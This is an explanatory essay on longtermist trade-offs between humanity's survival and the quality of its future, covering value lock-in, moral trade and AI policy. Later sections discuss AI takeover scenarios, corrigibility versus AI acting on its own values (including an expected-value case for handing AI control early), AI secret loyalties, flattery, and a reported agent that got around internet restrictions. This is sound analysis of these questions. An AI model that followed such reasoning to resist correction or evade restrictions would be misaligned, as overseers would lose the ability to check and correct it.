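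On the strictest views, no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. A later choice can then make survival better than extinction only if survivors would also relieve suffering that extinction would leave in place. If they merely avoided causing any such suffering themselves, survival and extinction would be equally good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that people who are very sure of a moral view also gain less from waiting, because they don't expect to learn anything about values from future people. They could still benefit from new facts.

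The forum essay recommends putting some effort into preventing the worst outcomes in advance, rather than raising the risk of extinction. As with halving future suffering, the gain can be much larger. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and c is one sixth, so that survival is worth −0.1 and the expected value of the whole future is −0.08. Lowering the chance of survival to 70% would raise the expected value only to −0.07. Raising c to one third would raise it to 0, a gain eight times as large. A rule that delayed space settlement until people could agree on safeguards against extreme suffering might help raise c.

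## Whether a mediocre future can be improved later

A mediocre future is worth more if it could later become an excellent one, so there is less reason to risk extinction to avoid it. A future's correctability is the chance that people will later notice what is wrong with it and fix it.

### What a chance of improvement is worth

Let m be the value of a mediocre future that never changes, and let r be the chance that it later becomes a best feasible one, worth 1. Its expected value is then

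(1 − r) × m + r × 1 = m + r(1 − m).

A gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is worth its chance of success, so it is the better choice only if that chance is greater than m + r(1 − m).

| Chance of later reaching the best (r) | Success the gamble needs if m = 0.1 | Success the gamble needs if m = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% |
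| 0.9 | 91% | 90% |

If a mediocre future is worth a tenth as much as the best one (m = 0.1), the gamble needs a 55% chance of success when the mediocre future has a 50% chance of later becoming the best one (r = 0.5), but only a 14.5% chance when r is 0.05. As r rises, m matters less. Even if a pleasant society is worth only 0.001 on a demanding view, a 50% chance of improvement makes it worth about half as much as the best.

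A society that can improve can usually also get worse. Suppose there is a chance d that it falls to some lower value, w. Its expected value becomes

m + r(1 − m) − d(m − w).

Suppose a mediocre society is worth m = 0.1, with a probability r = 0.05 of becoming excellent (worth 1) and a probability d = 0.1 of falling into something worse. If the fall ends in extinction (worth 0), the risk of falling lowers the society's expected value by only 0.01, to 0.135. If it ends in a terrible future worth −1, the risk lowers the expected value by 0.11, to 0.035, which is less than the 0.1 the society would be worth if it could never change. Someone who fears terrible futures might therefore prefer a society that is permanently mediocre.

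The value of r depends on how likely improvement is to come before lock-in. If a society has a 1% chance per century of becoming excellent and a 1% chance of becoming permanently mediocre, r is 0.5, because either is equally likely to come first. If the chance of permanent mediocrity is instead 19%, r is 0.05. Without lock-in or extinction, even a 1% chance of improvement per century would make an excellent future almost certain eventually.

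### Whether people will come to aim at the good

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains how a civilisation might achieve most of the feasible value even if few possible futures do. People might work out what makes a future good and then aim for it. The paper compares this to aircraft, which are common because engineers try to build them, even though very few arrangements of metal can fly.

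There are some reasons to think a mediocre future could improve. Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have improved over the last few centuries. Much moral disagreement comes from mistakes about facts or logic, which advanced AI could help to correct. Wealth might help too, because people's selfish wants tend to be satisfied sooner than their altruistic ones. A rich enough person with even a weak wish to do good might spend almost everything on it. Impartial people also have more reason to save for the distant future, so they might come to control more of the world's wealth.

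Past moral progress is weaker evidence than it seems, because we judge it by the values it gave us. Even by those values the record is mixed, as the growth of factory farming shows. Many people who suffered discrimination helped to end it by protesting and striking. Chickens can't do that, and future engineers could design digital servants that never complain.

Agreement today may not last either, because theories of wellbeing that now have similar practical implications would conflict once people could design new kinds of mind. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot are close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. If reflection is a random walk, the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far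 apart. This assumes that good arguments don't pull people towards the same views, which an optimist would dispute.

Many people may not want to follow the arguments at all. Even if you suspect that after very long reflection you would see no reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Forethought suspects that most people today would reject deferring to a wiser version of themselves, or would find that version alien. Others might want an AI adviser to reason only within their religion or ideology, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

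If there is a moral truth, people might refuse to learn it, or learn it and not care, just as an immortal dictator might. If there is no moral truth, it is hard to see why people would agree on the details. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently, and a small disagreement could mean that each loses most of what they value.

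The evidence on wealth isn't encouraging. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. Some selfish desires can also never be fully satisfied, such as the desire to live longer, to have more copies of oneself or to own a bigger monument than a rival.

Self-interest might still improve a mediocre future somewhat, since trade has made the world far richer even though few people were aiming for that. But the best experiences may be open only to minds very unlike ours, in which case nobody would create those experiences for their own benefit.

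### Trade between people who disagree

Forethought is more hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different values make exchanges that both sides think will improve the world. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have every other galaxy humanity can reach. Both groups would get a future close to the best they could imagine. People might also create things that satisfy two views at once, such as a society whose members are very happy and very wise.

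Trade achieves much less when each side wants as much as possible of one particular thing. Two groups who want to fill space with worship of different gods have little to offer each other. The same is probably true of most linear views. If the correct view is linear, the value of the future depends mainly on the share of resources that supporters of that view control at the start. Forethought very roughly guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences, who want the distant galaxies, as in the whole population. If one person in 100 is an altruist, then so is about one in ten people with linear preferences, and only some of those altruists will hold the correct view.

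Trade is therefore least likely to turn a mediocre future into an excellent one on the views that most favour risking extinction. If value has a low upper limit, a small share of space might be enough for a near-best future, but a common-sense utopia would already be worth a lot, so there is less reason to take the risk.

Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Suppose 1% of all resources go to carrying out such threats, the other 99% are used as well as possible, and each unit of harm counts 100 times as much as a unit of good. The total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with the right values may lose most of their resources to extortion, since they may be less willing to make threats themselves. Forethought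 says it has not studied this problem in depth, despite its importance.

Trade can also fail for political reasons. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will have the correct view. Or a majority could ban things that only a minority values.

### How far the estimates moved

MacAskill revised his estimate of F twice in response to these arguments. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, he raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments for convergence and trade, then changed it to between 5% and 10% after studying them more closely. If the alternative were a guaranteed future worth F, a gamble for the best feasible future would have needed less than a 1% chance of success on his original estimate, and would need between 5% and 10% on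 his current one.

The new figures already include r, so adding it again would count it twice. They also limit how large r can be on average. If no surviving future has a negative value and F is 0.1, the chance of reaching a best feasible future can't be more than 10%, because a higher chance would push F above 0.1. An r of 0.5 is therefore far more optimistic than MacAskill is about surviving civilisations in general, though it might be reasonable for a peaceful society with free debate and no dominant group.

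### How mediocrity could become permanent

Societies have always changed, partly because rulers die, children reject some of their parents' values, and institutions drift from their founders' aims. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that new technology could remove all these sources of change.

A dominant government could make its constitution permanent by using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can. It could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put the AGI in charge of the police and army or build robot forces that obey the constitution. The government would keep copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster could destroy it. Whenever later versions seemed to have drifted, officials could reload the original and check them against it,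 as if Americans could still ask Madison and Hamilton how to interpret their constitution. Two countries could enforce a permanent treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's AI was built to do.

The first division of space might also last. An attacker would have to send forces across many light years, visible to the defenders and relying on information that was years out of date. The defenders could move their resources at random and surround their star with dust, since hitting even a speck at close to the speed of light would cause a violent explosion. They could also threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems would be easier to defend than to conquer, but he isn't confident. If he is right, whoever was richest or most powerful when settlement began might keep their share indefinitely. Forethought adds that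 ideas could still spread between star systems, so secure borders alone wouldn't stop a society from changing.

Rulers could also live much longer. A dictator might stop ageing, or train an AI to imitate him closely and fill the government and army with copies of it. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s.

A happy society could become permanent without a dictator to suppress dissent, because nobody would dissent. Its members might create AI citizens, and eventually children, who shared the values of the time. They might also alter their own minds so that they could never doubt a favourite religion or moral rule.

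A government doesn't need all this technology at once. MacAskill describes rulers who can initially hold power for only ten years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose their chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance that they never lose it is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81.

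If their chance of losing power stayed at 10% in every period, they would have only a 35% chance of keeping it through the first ten periods and would almost certainly lose it eventually.

### Whether lock-in is likely soon

MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will shape the future for as long as civilisation lasts. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

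His argument starts from forecasts of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. He thinks AGI would probably speed up technological progress so much that a country with a small lead could soon dominate the rest. Its leaders would want to protect that position, especially if they expected to live for a very long time. They would also have a defensible reason to extend surveillance and control, because the same progress might let small groups build weapons capable of killing billions.

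The economist Robin Hanson disputes this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He doubts that AI will advance suddenly enough for one power to take over. He also expects any civilisation from Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so no lock-in would be permanent. The first objection is more serious because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up. Even if he is right about aliens, a billion years is a very long time to be stuck with a mediocre future, and the aliens might not change much if star systems are easy to defend.

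MacAskill claims that societies have tended to be easy to shape at first and rigid later, a claim that *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critique of his 2022 book, calls contentious. He answers doubts based on history by comparing it to roulette, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that constant change can end, but not that it will end soon. The case for an early lock-in rests mostly on machines that nobody has built yet, especially AI that would keep the same goals for millions of years.

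A more general objection is that every effect except extinction eventually fades. If so, an excellent future would not last either, and accepting a higher risk of extinction to reach one would mean risking a permanent loss for a temporary gain. The gamble is worthwhile only if an excellent future would last, and whatever made it last might also make a mediocre future last.

There is also little reason to expect the values that last to be the best ones. *On the prospects of longtermism*, an article in *Bioethics*, agrees with MacAskill that values could become locked in, but argues that concern for the distant future is unlikely to be one of them as long as people favour themselves and those close to them.

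If MacAskill's estimate of the variance is right, about two-thirds of it will remain at the end of the century, so a mediocre society in 2100 could easily still be open to improvement.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

A society that can still change should care more about r than about how good life is now. MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a state from which society could steer towards a near-best future, so a society in that state has a very high r. If m is 0.1 and r is 0.9, the society is worth 0.91, even though life there might seem unremarkable. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will help.

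He contrasts this with designing an ideal society and trying to build it, as utopian thinkers have done since Plato. Many of their designs now look horrifying, and our descendants may think the same of ours. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one by one, which doesn't tell people how to set priorities when many huge problems arrive together.

His provisional list of what a viatopia needs begins with things that would be useful whatever goals people chose, such as wealth, knowledge, peace, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. People would also need to keep many futures possible, reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time and make decisions that give everyone as much as possible of what they value. These arrangements would have to be hard to overturn.

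The philosopher Toby Ord and MacAskill earlier promoted the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity, safe from calamity, would debate what the best society would be like. MacAskill now treats this as one possible form of viatopia. Forethought doubts that people will come to agree, and if it is right, viatopia has an advantage over the long reflection, because it could also succeed through trade between groups that never agree.

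Stability and openness can conflict, though. Rules strong enough to stop anyone from permanently seizing power would also be hard to change, so a viatopia might lock in its founders' mistakes about how to vote or debate. As a remedy, Forethought suggested in 2025 making new global institutions explicitly temporary and delaying decisions about who owns space. A time limit could also make the world government against bioterrorism the better choice, by keeping its drawbacks from lasting.

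Short periods of entrenchment can grow into longer ones, and MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that a free society could use the same process. An agreement that kept power widely shared for 10 years would give its members time to negotiate one that lasted 20.

### Whether extinction is final

Like a mediocre future, extinction might not be final, since another species or aliens might take humanity's place. MacAskill estimates that each has roughly a 50% chance of doing so. If the two chances are independent, there is about a 25% chance that nobody replaces us. Forethought concludes that if the replacements would be as good as we are on average, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if nobody could replace us.

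If F is 0.1 for every civilisation, the death of all humans would leave a future worth 0.075. A gamble with a chance p of reaching the best feasible future is therefore worth p + (1 − p) × 0.075. The break-even value of p falls from 14.5% to about 7.6% when r is 0.05, but only from 55% to about 51% when r is 0.5. So replacement matters most when the mediocre future would be hard to correct.

How well a civilisation that replaced ours would do also depends on moral convergence. If humans, aliens and other intelligent species would all reach similar moral views, it could do about as well as ours. If nobody converges, it would probably achieve little by our standards, but so would most human civilisations. Extinction would be an especially great loss if humans would come to agree with one another but not with other species. Forethought considers this third view, though common, less plausible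 than the other two, because shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target.

Forethought acknowledges that most readers will still expect aliens or another species to do worse than humanity. It also warns that the events most likely to end intelligent life on Earth would seriously threaten the planet's long-term habitability. The chance of replacement after such an event could therefore be much lower than 75%.

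### When the gamble regains its force

The reply that a mediocre future can be improved later fails if that future is about to become permanent and the gamble is the only alternative. Suppose extinction is worth 0, an excellent future is worth 1, and a future that stays mediocre is worth m = 0.1. The chance of later improvement, r, is 0.5 now, but some event will soon reduce it to 0.05. A gamble with a 30% chance of an excellent future and a 70% chance of extinction is worth 0.3. That is much less than the 0.55 today's society is worth, but about twice the 0.145 it will be worth after the event.

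Now suppose people could instead try to delay the event, with a 50% chance of keeping r at 0.5 and no added risk of extinction. That attempt is worth

0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.145 ≈ 0.35,

which is more than the gamble. An approaching lock-in is therefore not enough to justify the risk if there is a reasonable chance of postponing it safely.

Anyone powerful enough to stake humanity's survival on a better future can probably also delay decisions that would lock in a mediocre one, such as adopting a constitution or dividing up space. The clearest exception is a lock-in that somebody else is imposing. For example, a government might be about to gain permanent control of the world, and its opponents might be able to stop it only by starting a war that could kill everyone. To justify the war, they would need strong evidence that the government's control would be permanent. If the government would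 fall within a few centuries anyway, waiting would lose only a tiny part of the future's value, while the war could destroy all of it.

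## Decisions about advanced AI that may trade survival against quality

People who build and regulate advanced AI face choices that are less extreme than going to war to stop a permanent government, but that may also trade survival against the quality of the future. They have to decide whether AI systems should always accept human correction, whether one group should control the most powerful systems, whether to race a rival, and whether to slow down. Each decision depends partly on how bad it would be if AI took control from humanity, and that outcome doesn't fit neatly into S × F.

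### The value of a future that AI controls

An AI takeover can lower either S or F, depending on what the AI values. Suppose an AI with goals its makers never intended takes over and kills everyone. If it then fills space with machinery that feels nothing, humanity has gone extinct and the future is worth about 0. If it builds a civilisation of minds that live well, this doesn't count as extinction, because humanity has a morally valuable successor. An AI might also spare most people but waste nearly everything else, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

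Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would have only about a one-in-three chance of killing nearly all humans within a century. He made the estimate in a comment on *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025), which introduced a week of debate about extinction and the quality of the future.

Takeover is easier to value separately. Let H be the expected value of the future if people stay in control, A its value if AI takes over, and t the chance of a takeover. Leaving other risks aside, preventing a takeover is worth t × (H − A). If H is 0.1 and t is 20%, prevention is worth 0.02 when A is 0, 0.01 when A is 0.05, and 0.04 when A is −0.1 because the AI creates suffering on a huge scale. These figures exclude the deaths of people alive at the time.

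Some people think A is close to 0. In the written discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt to AI development, says AI successors probably wouldn't matter morally. He puts the chance that misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90% unless governments enforce a moratorium. David Manheim, another participant, also expects AI without feelings to consume everything for a worthless goal, partly because nobody knows how to create sentience. But people might create it by accident, which is why others worry about the treatment of digital minds.

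Greenblatt thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens could settle most of our part of the universe if life on Earth ended. He also thinks they would share far more of our preferences than a misaligned AI would. He therefore considers an AI takeover worse than the destruction of all life on Earth, but better if there are no aliens to take our place. So on his view, A can be above 0 and still be worse than what extinction would leave behind.

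Forethought is more hopeful about what AI might do with its power. An AI that cared somewhat about people could take over without violence, leave humanity flourishing and independent on Earth, and control only the resources beyond the solar system. It might use those resources for something worthless, for simulations in which it tortures its enemies, or for an alien but flourishing civilisation. If developers can influence which of these uses an AI would choose, they can raise A without making a takeover more likely.

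Part of the disagreement is about what makes a future great, and has little to do with AI. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts people who think a great future must be recognisably human with people who think it must be radically different, such as Dan Faggella, who writes about a "worthy successor" to humanity. On the first view, A is low even if the AI reflects carefully and does nothing cruel. On the second, A could be higher than H, so preventing a takeover could make the long-run future worse. Someone who ranks A above H could still think it monstrous to let an AI kill everybody.

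### Whether AI should accept correction or act on good values

There are several ways to make a powerful AI safe. A corrigible AI lets certain people interfere with it, so they can stop it from doing harm. Developers can also try to control an AI so that it couldn't do harm even if it tried, for example by having other AI systems watch it and report anything suspicious. A value-aligned AI wants to do good. Forethought thinks value alignment becomes more important if we care about the quality of the future.

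Leaders will probably rely heavily on AI advice if AI progress speeds up. An AI adviser with good character could push back when its user had narrow or selfish aims, as an honest presidential adviser would. Good values would also matter if human control failed, or if a pandemic killed everyone and AI systems kept running. An AI can provide these benefits without resisting correction, so in these cases developers could raise F without lowering S.

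Developers face this trade-off when they decide how independent an AI's moral judgement should be. MacAskill would like AI systems to be unsure what is right and to want whatever is actually good, even if it differs from what their makers believe. He thinks this may be an easier target than giving them the right values from the start. An AI with a slightly flawed method of moral reflection might correct its mistakes, while one with slightly flawed values would be more likely to protect those values. But an AI that can revise its values is harder to predict, and it might decide that the people correcting it are wrong.

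MacAskill doubts that companies will build such systems. They want models that make predictable judgements and don't say controversial things, and the danger of losing control is a better reason for caution. He sees potentially "real and major trade-offs" between good values and corrigibility, but he doesn't propose giving up corrigibility, because he thinks it makes a takeover less likely and gives people more time to get the values right.

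A low estimate of F can make it tempting to hand over control to AI early. Suppose the future is worth 0.08 if AI remains correctable, as in MacAskill's illustration. An AI acting on its own values would lead to a future worth 0.5 if those values were good and 0 if they weren't. With a 30% chance of good values, the expected value of letting it do so would be 0.15, almost twice as much.

But developers could keep the AI correctable while they check its values. If the check were reliable, they would hand over control only when the values were good. The future would then be worth

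0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.08 ≈ 0.21.

Waiting is better than handing over control immediately if the chance of developing a reliable check in time is above about 56%. A future shaped by bad values could also be worse than extinction. If it were worth −0.1 instead of 0, handing over control immediately would be worth only 0.08, so the developers would gain nothing by it even if they could never check.

The checking may be very hard. Moorhouse sees no reason why AI couldn't reason about morality as people do, but he notes that developers can train a skill more easily when they have many undisputed right answers. Moral questions have few of these, so an AI might instead learn to tell people what they want to hear.

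Anthropic tries to combine the two approaches in its constitution for Claude (January 2026), which describes the character the company wants its AI models to have. It wants Claude to have good values, but to give higher priority to not undermining human oversight. Its main reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could end up with harmful values or mistaken beliefs without realising it, and people need to be able to find and correct the problem. Claude may still object to an instruction or refuse it, but it shouldn't use deception or sabotage to avoid correction.

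Anthropic accepts that this rule will sometimes prevent an AI from doing something good. It therefore gives up some possible quality for a better chance of survival, at least until people can verify what an AI values. It also hopes that good character will provide some protection if the commitment to oversight fails. This is sensible while nobody can reliably tell good values from convincing imitations, but the benefits depend on who corrects the AI, because a perfectly corrigible AI controlled by a tyrant would strengthen the tyranny.

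Developers could also make an AI averse to risk, with a low limit on how much it could gain, as Forethought suggests. Such an AI would have little reason to try to take over the world.

### Whether to concentrate control over AI

If one country or group of countries were far ahead in AI, it could pause when it saw danger without worrying that a rival would overtake it. A single international project might have the same advantage. Concentrating control could therefore raise S, but it might also let a few people rule permanently, which would lower F. Refusing to concentrate control would be a survival gamble, just as it would be to refuse a world government that protects against bioterrorism.

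Forethought explains how a technical project might become a government without anyone planning it. Whoever builds a superintelligence has to decide whom it will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. The board would also decide what to do when the AI's rules were unclear. If AI soon did more than 99% of the work in the economy, the board would have enormous power and could choose whether to give any of it back.

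A smaller group could also seize power from within. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, whose analysis Forethought draws on, warn that AI systems might be loyal to individual leaders instead of institutions, or have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. A few people might also gain exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Suppose concentrating control raises S from 0.8 to 0.9, and F starts at 0.1. Concentrating control is then worthwhile only if F stays above about 0.089. If permanent rule by a few would reduce the value of a surviving future to 0.02, an added 14% chance of such rule cancels the benefit. If such rule would leave a future of almost no value, it counts as an existential catastrophe and lowers S directly. In that case, preventing a 10% risk of AI takeover would gain nothing if it created an equal risk of such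 rule.

How much concentration of power to accept therefore depends on which danger is more likely. Greenblatt thinks a human dictatorship would be better than a misaligned AI takeover but worse than a world about as democratic as ours. Someone who agrees with him and shares Colbourn's estimate of the risk might accept a lot of concentration. Matrice Jacobine, a commenter in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), expects AI to be fairly easy to align but hard to govern, and so thinks governments or companies might use it to lock in a terrible future. On that view, concentration would prevent little and could cause the disaster people should fear most.

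Forethought looks for arrangements that would reduce both dangers. A leading country could divide power among several companies, or democratic countries could share the lead. Governments could require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and armies could buy their AI from more than one supplier. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are already essential to the chip supply chain, and they could stop one country from holding all the power by strengthening that position.

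An international project could also begin with a temporary charter. The founders of Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, started with interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A similar charter for AI would help only if its members could still enforce its deadline after one of them gained control of a superintelligence.

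However, if power is divided among companies in the leading country that compete with one another, they may lose much of the freedom to stop development that made the lead valuable. A shared project with strong internal checks seems more promising, but governments would have to trust one another enough to create it.

### Whether to race an authoritarian rival

Racing an authoritarian rival to develop AI could raise F by making it more likely that democracies shape the future, but it could lower S because people in a hurry may skip safety work or start a war. Forethought's proposals for preventing autocracies from dominating include speeding up democratic AI development by removing unnecessary regulations while keeping safety measures. It acknowledges that some of its proposals could fuel an arms race.

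Suppose a future shaped by democracies would be worth 0.1 and one shaped by the rival would be worth 0.04. Racing raises the democracies' chance of winning from 50% to 70%, so F rises from 0.07 to 0.082. Under the break-even rule, the probability of survival could then fall from 0.8 to about 0.68. If the rival's future were worth 0.08, the probability could fall only to about 0.77. Both limits assume that the rival doesn't respond. If it speeds up too and the odds return to 50%, everyone faces a higher risk of extinction with no increase in F.

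A democracy that wins the race might also become autocratic. Governments have had to bargain with their citizens partly because they needed them as workers and soldiers, and Forethought thinks even democratic countries could become autocratic once AI does those jobs. It therefore wants to prevent any single country from dominating. If a democratic winner might become a dictatorship, a race can justify much less risk than the figures above suggest.

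Democracies could also try to slow a rival instead of speeding up themselves. They could protect their AI models from theft, restrict exports of advanced chips and avoid building large data centres in autocracies. This would give the leading country time to be careful later. The plan raises S only if that country does slow down when AI becomes dangerous, which its leaders may find hard when they seem close to winning.

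An agreement could reduce the incentive to race. China might let the United States develop superintelligence first, under verification, if the United States promises to share the benefits and respect China's sovereignty. Forethought argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. This is true for most governments, which would gain little from the last fifth of so much wealth. Someone who thinks value rises linearly with resources would find the two equally good and have no reason to race for the whole pie. They would prefer the agreement if it also lowered the chance of a catastrophe.

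### Whether to slow down

Slowing AI development could avoid the trade. It would raise S by giving researchers more time to find dangerous flaws. Societies would also have more time to decide about digital minds, space and political power, which could raise F. Forethought supports slowing the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI might improve itself extremely quickly, because this could delay many irreversible decisions at once.

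The main difficulty is that each country might gain by speeding up while the others wait. Forethought thinks this problem may be smaller than it looks. Spies would probably discover a secret acceleration, and the other side could respond, so countries would have a reason to keep cooperating. Political leaders also have much to lose from sudden change, because an economy that doubled every six months could destabilize any existing government, including those of the United States and China.

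Governments would struggle to detect better software, but they could more easily see new chip factories and power stations. They might agree to build only a certain number each year. A leading country could also keep people involved in important decisions or require safety tests for any AI that helps develop new AI.

Forethought suggests paying AI systems for their work. This would make AI labour more expensive and progress slower. It would also give AI systems less reason to seize power, and it might be fair if they have moral status. But Forethought warns that giving them too many rights too early could make a loss of human control more likely.

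A badly designed slowdown could lower both S and F. If only the most careful countries obeyed the rules, a more reckless or authoritarian one might take the lead. People alive now would also wait longer for any benefits, and some would die before receiving them. Bostrom emphasises this cost in his comparison with surgery.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a questioner disagreed with MacAskill about when to pause AI. MacAskill expects surviving civilisations to miss most of the achievable value, so the questioner was surprised that he wanted a pause after AI reached human level instead of immediately. The questioner argued that every year without a pause wastes opportunities to improve the future. During a pause, researchers could work out how AI should reason about morality and make morally independent AI safer, while others persuaded companies to take these questions seriously.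 The first human-level systems might then give good moral advice instead of flattery.

In reply, another participant tentatively preferred an international pause in two years to one now, because a pause might achieve ten times as much once AI could help with such problems. The same participant thought a world about to begin an international pause would be better than the actual one, supported work to make a pause possible, and took seriously the worry that arguing about the exact date could make any pause less likely.

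Pessimism about quality therefore doesn't determine when to pause. If a later pause would do ten times as much good as an immediate one, waiting is better even if the later pause is only a fifth as likely to happen. This assumes nothing goes irreversibly wrong in between. Someone who expects a takeover or a permanent concentration of power within two years should want the pause now.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Later that month, OpenAI paused training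 of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India.

OpenAI paused in response to a safety failure, not because of doubts about how good the future would be. Time gained for safety could also improve F, but only if somebody uses it to work on questions other than safety.

### The 2025 debate week

The Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as possible, held *Existential Choices Debate Week* from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants voted on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the claim that it is better, "on the margin", to work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive".

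Tremlett, who organised the debate, defined its terms. "On the margin" meant where the next available person or donation would do the most good. "Our" referred to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including digital minds, so it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems killed every human and then lived good lives. Efforts counted as improving futures where we survive only if they worked by some means other than reducing extinction risk.

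Of the commenters whose position is shown in the debate's discussion thread, nearly twice as many disagreed with the statement as agreed. This suggests that many participants favoured work on quality, but is weak evidence even about them, because people chose whether to take part and whether to comment, and many comments show no position.

Participants also interpreted the statement differently. William Kiely ignored the official definition of extinction because it excluded cases where AI replaced humanity, and he agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed, although he thought the danger from AI deserved the most attention. He expected intelligent life to continue in some form after most AI disasters, so he counted preventing them as work on the future's quality. A note on the debate's page, which a commenter attributes to MacAskill, predicted this confusion.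 Under the official definition, someone could vote for quality because their top priority was stopping superintelligence from killing every human.

The definition also affected estimates of the danger. In the symposium that Tremlett hosted, Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%, since he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI survivors. MacAskill gave 1–5% for a slightly different event, in which humans and most other mammals die out and no technological species ever evolves again. Mogensen thought an engineered pandemic might be the most important case, because it could wipe out humanity, and another species would probably never develop a technological culture like ours.

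The participants also disagreed about how long improvements would last. Mogensen worried that better values and institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

Others disagreed because they cared mainly about suffering or thought people could do little to reduce extinction risk, not because they were aiming for an excellent future. Even a clear majority for quality would not have shown that voters would accept a lower chance of survival, since the vote was only about where extra effort would do the most good.

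In practice, the same work often improves both humanity's chance of survival and the quality of its future. Dan Keys, commenting on the announcement, compared preventing an AI takeover to preventing a serious car crash, which could kill you, or make your life much worse if you survived. Forethought makes a similar argument about wars and pandemics that kill billions of people but not everyone. The survivors might lose their democracies and become less trusting and cooperative, so preventing these disasters could improve the future even if humanity would have survived them.

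In *jackva's quick takes*, the forum user jackva criticised the debate, arguing that few actions predictably help only survival or only the quality of the future, and that publicly discussing trade-offs between extinction and other losses could drive away potential allies. Tremlett was less sure that such actions are so rare, and the choices about AI give that doubt some support. Better safety tests can serve both aims, but a developer deciding how much moral independence to give an AI, or a government deciding whether to race to develop AI, may have to give up some of one aim for the other.

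Forethought says some of its proposals for improving the future complement efforts to reduce existential risk, while others might conflict with them. It also expects many to prove misguided or even harmful after further study. Anyone who wants to use one of these proposals therefore still has to estimate how it would affect the chance of survival.
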